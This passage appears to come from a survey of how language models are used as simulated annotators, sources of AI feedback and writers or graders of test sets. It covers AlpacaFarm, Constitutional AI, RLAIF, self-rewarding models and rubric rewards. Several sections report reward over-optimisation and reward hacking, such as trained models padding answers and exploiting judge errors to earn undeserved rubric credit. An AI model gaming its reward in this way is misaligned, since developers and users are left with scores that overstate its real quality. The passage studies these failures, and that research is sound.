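The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Easy cases raise that figure, since any sensible judge ranks GPT-4 first and an untuned base model last. For the six methods that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94.

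With six methods, a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent methods swapped places in the ranking. This result was lucky, because the starting model led Binary FeedME by only 0.1 points in simulation, and each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7 points. If those two had also swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.83.

The two fine-tuned models changed places between the human and simulated rankings. People preferred the one trained on 10,000 examples, 44.3% to 40.7%, while the simulated annotators preferred the one trained on 52,000, 39.2% to 36.7%. Both gaps are small. The other reversal involved ChatGPT, which was 2.2 points behind PPO in the human ranking and 14.6 points ahead in the simulated one. Dubois and colleagues don't consider either reversal a major mistake, and they doubt that a 7-billion-parameter model is much better than ChatGPT. But the 14.6-point gap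 is too large to be due to chance. The simulated annotators tended to favour responses from their own underlying model, which may have helped ChatGPT, and the PPO model in the simulated comparison was also trained on noisier labels.

A harder problem is that the simulator helped choose which methods people would evaluate. Quark and binary reward conditioning did badly during development, so people never evaluated them. The correlation therefore can't show whether the simulator wrongly rejected a good method.

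### The over-optimisation that GPT-4 hid

The reward of the chosen responses keeps rising with more PPO steps or more samples in best-of-$n$, but with human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-$n$ with about 16 samples.

Drawing more samples can hurt when the reward model is flawed. Suppose one response in 500 is poor but, because of such a flaw, gets a higher reward than any good response. The chance that the samples include such a response, which is then selected, is 3% in best-of-16 and 87% in best-of-1024.

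The flipped pool reproduced the rise and fall in win rates, but the single GPT-4 annotator did not. When GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results, win rates kept improving, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, whereas people rated PPO higher. A researcher who relied on that annotator would have trained for too long and picked the wrong method, even though the annotator agreed well with people.

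Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-$n$ to separate the effects of the pool and the flips. The pool without flips showed no over-optimisation, but GPT-4 with flips did, and the effect was strongest with both. So the random flips caused most of the over-optimisation, and the 13 varied prompts contributed little.

The researchers tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced over-optimisation. The match with human results is therefore partly due to that choice. The experiment shows that about as much noise as human labels contain is enough to cause over-optimisation, but it doesn't show that human labels cause it in the same way.

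### Faithful labels train worse models

If the flipped pool imitates people best, it might also train the best model. Dubois and colleagues tested this by having people judge PPO models trained on labels from three sources.

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the flipped pool | 43% |

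Training on the faithful simulator's labels gave no improvement, while training on the GPT-4 labels gave about half the gain of training on human labels. The flips are meant to destroy information, which helps test how a method behaves with noisy labels but doesn't benefit a model meant for users.

Human labels gave the best result even though they were noisier than GPT-4's. Their noise presumably hurt training less than GPT-4's consistent disagreements with the people who judged the final models. However, the 5-point gap is only about two standard errors, and the comparison covers one small model.

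A simulated annotator needs realistic noise when the goal is to compare training methods, but should have as little noise as possible when the goal is to train a model. Constitutional AI uses AI feedback to train models and adds no noise to it.

AlpacaFarm's evidence comes from a narrow setting. All the trained models started from LLaMA 7B, and the requests were simple and had no follow-up messages. The crowdworkers were a small, selected group, listed as 16 people in the main text and 13 in the limitations. The simulator also needs an annotator much stronger than the model under study, which developers of the strongest models don't have.

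The preference for longer responses is another concern. The starting model's responses averaged 278 characters, and those of the best PPO model trained on human labels averaged 683. The extra text wasn't always true. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human labels gave a much fuller history, but said Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. The one trained on simulated labels said the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium".

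### Over-optimisation in later experiments

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reused AlpacaFarm's instructions to test whether fresh labels fix over-optimisation. Their simulated labeller was a 7-billion-parameter reward model released with AlpacaFarm and trained on its human labels, and they treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models, starting at 70 million parameters, on its choices, then used those models' rewards to train a 410-million-parameter language model.

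They repeated the cycle four times, each time with new labels on the latest model's responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when each new reward model was trained on the labels from all rounds so far. The gains mostly tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

In this experiment, a single fixed model supplied all the labels, much like the GPT-4 annotator that produced no over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm. Varied annotators are evidently not the only cause of over-optimisation. A reward model that is too small, or trained on too few labels, also makes mistakes that training can exploit.

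*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports the same decline with human evaluators, who judged a PPO model better after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while its reward kept rising. In a separate test, 15% label noise lowered the true score of every training method tried.

Two later experiments examined how label noise affects the reward model itself. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary, the same share as AlpacaFarm's coin tosses. The reward model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, which tests whether it picks the better of two responses and where chance is 0.5. With all the labels arbitrary, it scored 0.532. A reward model trained on very noisy labels can thus still score well above chance on a fixed test. Over-optimisation is a harder test, because the language model in training generates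 new responses and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that rewards learned from noisy preference labels can overrate long responses. Its researchers swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences. At 50%, the labels contain no information, but the rewards had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

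Random flips don't change the order of the annotators' preferences, but they can make a reward model trained on them rely more on length. AlpacaFarm's results are consistent with this. After 80 steps, the PPO model trained on the flipped pool wrote 863 characters on average, compared with 624 for the one trained on human labels. The weaker penalty on drift could also explain the difference.

### Do newer models agree with people?

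AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators are now obsolete, but replacing them with better models doesn't ensure agreement with human annotators, because agreement depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on preference pairs, the case closest to AlpacaFarm. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured it on whether a response broke a specific written rule, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured it on judgments of suggestions for improving user interfaces. Some of the figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

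| Study | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, preference pairs | 66% | 65% |
| *TaP*, preference pairs | Nearly 80% | About 80% to 90% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, broken rules | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations*, interface advice | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.48 with GPT-5.4, 0.59 with GPT-5.5 |

The model nearly matched people when it had a clear rule to apply. It did worse on interface advice, which calls for expert judgement, although the newer model narrowed the gap.

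In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which is more than people did. Such agreement can mean that the models are all correct or that they share the same habits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, concluded that its three judge models shared habits. They ranked the systems consistently, but their scores followed a pattern common to the models rather than the human assessment.

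*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent test. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with a model's label, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this 300 times with different samples of items and labels. The model passes if the researchers can be statistically confident that it doesn't reduce agreement by more than a small margin, which by default is 10% of the existing disagreement.

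Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, although most models could handle only some of the datasets. Of the 201 model-dataset combinations, 35.3% passed with a standard prompt and 47.3% passed with the best prompt for each combination. The task mattered more than the model. All models passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others.

One of the datasets, MultiPref, contains human preferences between responses, and agreement among people was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance. Substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while substituting either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered it to 0.12.

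### Do they disagree as people do?

The rise in agreement from 0.28 to 0.33 is welcome if the goal is one good label per item, but it is a small failure for a simulator because the substituted labels vary less than human ones. Agreement rose in 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with the standard prompt. Omar and colleagues therefore also propose a stricter test, which fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. On MultiPref, the margin is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.28) = 0.072$, so a rise of 0.05 is still within the margin.

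A model can also pass on average while misrepresenting a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed with Latinx annotators.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) defines matching spread more exactly. If a share $p$ of people choose a label, the variance of their choices is $p(1-p)$. A simulator should have high variance on the items where people do, and its share also has to be close to the human one, because shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance, 0.16, but opposite majorities.

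Models don't reproduce human disagreement well. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how widely a single model spread its probability over the possible verdicts. The spread correlated only weakly with human disagreement on 961 comparisons of chatbot responses. In *EuroExec* (2026), which concerns business decisions, a model judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with one another. The judge had exaggerated the differences between systems, rating the best too high and the worst too low, and this strengthened the correlation. Like the model that always picks the friendly note, it matched people better than another person would because it was less varied.

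Disagreement between models may predict human disagreement better than one model's uncertainty does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had several models label texts from 14 studies. The models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that also divided people. This supports AlpacaFarm's use of several underlying models, and it suggests that differences between models are a more realistic source of noise than flipping labels at a uniform rate. The result may not carry over to choosing between two responses, though, because labelling a text by written rules is a narrower task.

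### Do they rank systems as people do?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compared judge models' rankings of LLM systems with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' responses. The best combinations of judge and test set had rank correlations above 0.9. Agreement was much worse among systems of similar quality, even after the researchers excluded pairs too close for human votes to separate. Researchers who train one base model in several ways have to rank similar systems like these. The judges that agreed best with humans on single comparisons weren't always the best at ranking systems.

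Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five current models as judges on 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes involved nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders and repeated the whole judgement three times for a sample of about 500 votes.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Same verdict all three times |
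|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 | 81% |

Before collecting the data, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would hold up even if agreement on single votes was low. That was true of only two judges. The two larger Claude models were further from the voters than the small one, but they may still have been right more often, since Arena votes record what users liked rather than what was correct.

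Careless votes partly explain the low kappas. Each comparison has a single vote, so a careless one counts against every judge. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges picked the same response. Careless votes tend to cancel out in a ranking, so they can't easily explain GPT-6 Luna's 15 errors. The study is small, and Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they disclose this.

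Collecting more labels from a poorly matched judge may not help. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of systems, Opus, Sonnet and Luna failed to settle on the human winner in 26% to 70% of the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference. Gemini and Haiku usually needed only 25 verdicts, while people often needed more.

Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which kind of judge they have. Adding a second judge from another company helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and it left a conclusion for just 35% of the comparisons that involved Luna. Checking Gemini and Haiku against each other didn't help, and the one wrong conclusion each reached was the same.

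## Training on a model's judgements instead of human labels

AI feedback only has to produce a better model, so the test is whether people prefer that model, even if some of the labels differ from those an average person would give. Unlike a simulated annotator's labels, AI feedback doesn't need to reproduce human disagreement.

### Written principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without using any human labels of harm. They instead wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

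The first stage produces instruction data. Bai and colleagues gave about 183,000 requests to a model trained on human preferences for helpfulness but not harmlessness. They then prompted the model to criticise its response under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, for four rounds in all. In one example, the model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, wrote in its critique that hacking is an invasion of privacy and might be illegal, and then advised the user against it. They fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful responses. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

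The second stage produces preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful request, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. The label is not a single choice but the probability that the feedback model gives to each option. If that probability is $q$ for response A, and the reward model's own probability is $P$, the training penalty is

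$$-q\log P-(1-q)\log(1-P)$$

The penalty is lowest when $P$ equals $q$, so an uncertain label produces a small difference in reward between the two responses. One reward model was trained on these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed as usual.

Labels of exactly 0 or 1 gave much worse results. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it became almost certain of its choice, so Bai and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses. A 60% label corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. On average, training on 60% labels has the same effect as flipping 40% of completely certain labels, but without the random mistakes.

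Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The human labels came from an earlier project in which workers had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained the objection, and they acknowledge that this probably lowered the older model's score. The result shows that clear principles can work better than labels gathered for a somewhat different purpose, but not that the feedback model is a better judge than a person with the same instructions.

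After too much training, the new models also over-optimised, adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests.

### A direct comparison with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same procedure using labels from a model (RLAIF). For each pair of responses, Google's PaLM 2 Large generated an assessment of both, then a probability that each was the better one. These labels were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. People then ranked the trained models' responses.

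| Comparison | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels is statistically significant. In a third task, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

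A much weaker labeller worked almost as well. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large version. But a model trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% achieved with the large version's labels. Presumably many of the extra mistakes were inconsistent, so the reward model could average them out.

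Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. Instead, the labeller scored each new response directly during training. Its score was the average of the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability it gave each one. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, people preferred the summaries produced this way to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. Direct scoring avoids the problem that a reward model, which learns from the student's early responses, can become out of date as the student changes.

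On helpful dialogue, the direct labeller was the same model that training started from. People preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 66% of the time, so the original could evidently pick out better responses than it usually wrote.

### Ratings of many models' answers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected responses of widely varying quality to make a dataset that other developers could use. For each of about 64,000 instructions, it collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad responses. This makes style a less reliable shortcut for judging quality when a reward model is trained on the data.

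GPT-4 scored the four responses together, rating each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave reasons for its scores. In each of the dataset's 340,000 preference pairs, the preferred response was the one with the higher average of the four scores.

A reward model trained only on these pairs predicted human preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Mixing in human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%. The gain was 4 to 7 points on the three datasets whose training data was in the mix, but only 0.1 on the fourth, so the human labels mostly improved predictions on the datasets they came from.

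Reinforcement learning with the mixed reward model raised a 13-billion-parameter chat model's average win rate on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons but had also supplied the AI labels, so Cui and colleagues had three people judge a sample. On 266 pairs where at least two of the three agreed, the average win rate was 64.3% by the human judgements and 67.3% by GPT-4's.

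These averages are similar because disagreements on individual benchmarks happened to cancel out. On one benchmark, people gave the trained model a win rate of 46.3%, while GPT-4 gave it 61.0%. On another, people gave it 68.1% and GPT-4 gave it 57.1%. Although each figure comes from at most 100 pairs, the similar averages are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

### A model that judges its own responses

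In *UltraFeedback* the judge stays the same throughout training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve with the student, so they used one model, Llama 2 70B, for both jobs. It first learned from 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and responses, and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgements, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each later round has five steps:

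1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions by the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each instruction.
3. It scores each response out of 5 three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, trains the next version on these pairs.

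| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seed data and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

Without the judging examples, the model ranked only 65.1% of pairs correctly. Most of the improvement in its judgement therefore came from data filtered using people's rankings, and three percentage points came from training on its own judgements.

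The win rates came from GPT-4's judgements, with no adjustment for length, and the responses more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions blind, with three judgements per instruction, and found the same upward trend. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version on new human preferences, so the experiment can't show how self-judging compares with using new human labels.

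### Grading against a rubric

A single score leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric instead lists what a good response to one particular instruction should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria from reference answers in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 responses to each question, and reinforcement learning made the above-average ones more probable. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

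$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the dose), three important, one optional and one pitfall, so the weights total 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 81%. A short response that gives the formula and correct dose, avoids the pitfall and meets no other criteria gets only 2.9/5.3, or 55%. Summing the weights can therefore give a thorough response with a dangerous mistake a higher score than a brief, correct one.

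The best results came from a different version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues compared the alternatives on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose grading criteria come from physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
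| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the human-written ones only when the model had a reference answer. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the main tests, so a student model could score higher by learning to give answers that GPT-4o-mini mistakenly accepts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At each checkpoint, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the responses with the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated how often all three models rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit.

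With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The judges often gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion, only implied a point, or gave a related idea instead of the right one. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores when the required content is absent.

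A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so extra text usually lowered the score only slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the rubric's balance caused the decline, and they ran each setting only once.

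Other recent work speeds up the grading or combines the verdicts differently. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, graded with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A student trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, improved results by 1.7 points by treating the verdicts as evidence of overall quality, much as some examinations do with answers, instead of adding them up.

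Both results are rubric scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer the responses. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model whose rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined with further training. As a small outside check, it also tested the model on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses meet the constraints. Performance rose or stayed level for eight of nine instruction types.

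### Biases that training can amplify

Many judges favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially in smaller models. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose $q$ is the judge's preference for response A on the logistic scale, and $b$ is the advantage of coming first. The averaged probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q+b)}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-b)}}\right]$$

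If the responses are equally good, $q$ is 0 and the average is exactly 50%, however large the bias. But if $q$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 2, the average is 55%, while an unbiased judge would give 62%. The correction removes the unfair advantage but doesn't recover all the information lost to the bias.

A reward model scores one response at a time, and its input doesn't include the order in which the judge was shown the responses. If that order is random, position bias only adds noise to the reward model's training. Length bias is more dangerous because length is a property of the response itself, so the student can learn to exploit it.

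People also tend to prefer longer responses, but optimisation can greatly amplify a modest preference. In the self-rewarding experiment, average response length grew 2.3-fold in two rounds. In the medical rubric experiment with the stronger judge, conciseness fell by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale.

Researchers can adjust for output length when they evaluate the trained model. Lee and colleagues found that their gains on summaries and helpful dialogue remained after this adjustment. On another dataset of human preferences, neither AI nor human labels gave a meaningful improvement after the adjustment. Adjusting for length prevents researchers from mistaking longer outputs for progress, but it doesn't make the model's outputs shorter.

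Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own responses, is harder to measure because those responses may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. If a judge picks its own responses in 70% of pairs and people pick them in 60%, only the difference of 10 points is evidence of bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate bias from merit by using tasks with verifiable answers or adjusting for response quality. Some judges also favour models that behave similarly to them, and some favour models from their own family even when using rubrics. A judge can also favour a student model trained on text from a model related to the judge, which is called preference leakage.

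A panel of judge models from several companies reduces dependence on one model's preferences, but the judges can still agree on a wrong conclusion, as two judges from different companies did in Han and Kim's experiment.

### Can a model's judgement replace a person's?

The usual argument for training on a model's judgements is that models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, that human labels are inconsistent, and that judging a response is easier than writing one.

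On ordinary requests in Cui and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Chance agreement was 33%, because ties were possible. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% for people. The model's figure may be inflated, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. With its best prompts, the model reached only 69% on helpful dialogue and 72% on harmless dialogue.

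Disagreements also matter more in some tasks than in others. On reasoning questions, GPT-4's results differed noticeably from the human annotators', while an expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the annotators'. High average agreement can hide consistent errors like GPT-4's, which training would then reinforce.

Some of the inconsistency in human labels comes from unclear or changing instructions. The labels that rewarded evasive replies may have followed the original instructions well. A mistaken goal is easier to correct when a model does the labelling, because developers can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel every comparison, while people would have to start again. This doesn't make each judgement more accurate.

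The claim that judging is easier than writing has direct support from the dialogue model that improved on its own scores. It is less convincing in mathematics, where checking an answer may require solving the problem. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to a response. If training maximises that reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drift from the current model, the next model satisfies

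$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the current probability of response $y$ to request $x$. With $\beta=1$, each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. Suppose a model asked for Tanzania's capital has a 60% chance of answering Dar es Salaam and a 40% chance of answering Dodoma, which is correct. After one round the probabilities are 69% and 31%, and after two they are 84% and 16%. If the model had started with 60% on Dodoma, the same process would have made it more reliable.

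Such rewards can therefore work well when the most probable answer is usually right, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites experiments in which they beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But they also strengthen any error that the judge and student share. Real judges use more information than this, but two different judges may still have similar weaknesses. In the rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same.

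### Where developers still collect human labels

People still supply labels where a model's judgement needs a starting point or a check. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness, and the self-rewarding model learned to judge from human rankings. In medicine, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with expert graders before relying on it. Leading companies still buy human preference data. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

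## Test sets written or graded by language models

Developers also use language models to write and grade the tests that show whether training worked. A generated test has to meet four requirements:

- each item measures the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure;
- the answer key or grading is correct;
- the items are hard enough to separate one model from another;
- neither the items nor the grading share a source with the training data.

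Careful readers can check whether an item belongs in the test and whether its answer is right. Measuring difficulty requires running several models on the test. Reading the test can't establish whether it is independent of the training data, because that depends on how developers made the data.

### Writing questions for a named behaviour

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic described the basic method in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). To test whether a model flatters its users, for example, a developer describes flattery to a language model and asks for yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I praise a friend's terrible poem to keep her happy?", along with the answer a flatterer would give. A second model rates how well each question fits the description and whether the answer is right, and a program keeps the best ones. People then check a sample,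 because both models may misjudge flattery in the same way.

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic with facts from a passage.

Prompting the model with the original crowdworker instructions produced few valid questions. The first prompts designed for the model did little better, with 37.5% of questions valid for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. Results improved when the model wrote eight questions per passage and a program kept the first one that passed a series of filters. Each filter was a separate request to a model. One DROP filter, for example, rejected questions that needed outside knowledge, such as a player's statistics.

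In the final check, one of the researchers reviewed samples of at least 100 questions and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The same DROP prompt had scored 100% on a sample of 16 during development. A prompt that produces valid questions 88.7% of the time has about a 15% chance of a perfect score on 16 questions, and a perfect score is more likely when researchers try several prompts and keep the best.

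The figures also depend on who checks the questions. Gill and colleagues recruited 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated questions with the human-written originals. The researchers accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions, while the paper's author accepted 77.4% of the same set. But the researchers accepted only 58.1% of the CondaQA originals. For DROP, they accepted 81.2% of the generated questions and 78.1% of the originals. With about 30 questions of each kind per test, these gaps are too small to show that the generated questions were better, but there was no sign that they were worse.

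### Valid questions can be too easy

Gill and colleagues then ran five models on both versions of each test, using only generated items that one of the researchers had judged valid. They collected three human answers to each generated question and kept the question if at least two agreed, so errors in the answer key probably explain little of the difference in scores between the two versions. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and word overlap with the correct answer for DROP, both as percentages.

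| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated versions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained only 3 points on CondaQA, much less than GPT-4o or o3-mini. Models doing well on their own questions therefore doesn't fully explain why the generated version was easier. The human-written CondaQA questions were longer, and Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the generated ones more predictable.

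An easier test can still rank models correctly. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) checks a generated test by correlating models' accuracy on it with their accuracy on human-written questions. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation is 0.94 for DROP, where all five models keep the same order, and about zero for CondaQA, where GPT-4o moves from last place to first.

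CondaQA also has a stricter score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. One version might describe a fire that spared only a guitar and a car, and another a fire that spared only the car. The model must answer correctly for each version whether the owner could still play the guitar. Llama had the best score on the human-written sets (51.2%) and the worst on the generated ones (36.4%). But these percentages are consistent with only about 44 sets of each kind, so each has a standard error of seven or eight points. The decrease in difficulty on DROP is much better established than the change in ranking on CondaQA.

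### Selecting hard prompts from user logs

Developers can avoid generated questions by having a model select real ones. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced a program called BenchBuilder for this purpose and used it to make Arena-Hard, a test of 500 prompts. It works in five steps:

1. The program takes 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena and removes duplicates, longer conversations and text in languages other than English.
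2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sort the rest into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo counts how many of seven qualities each prompt has: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world use.
4. The program discards prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that average below five.
5. It picks 250 of the remaining topics at random and draws two prompts from each.

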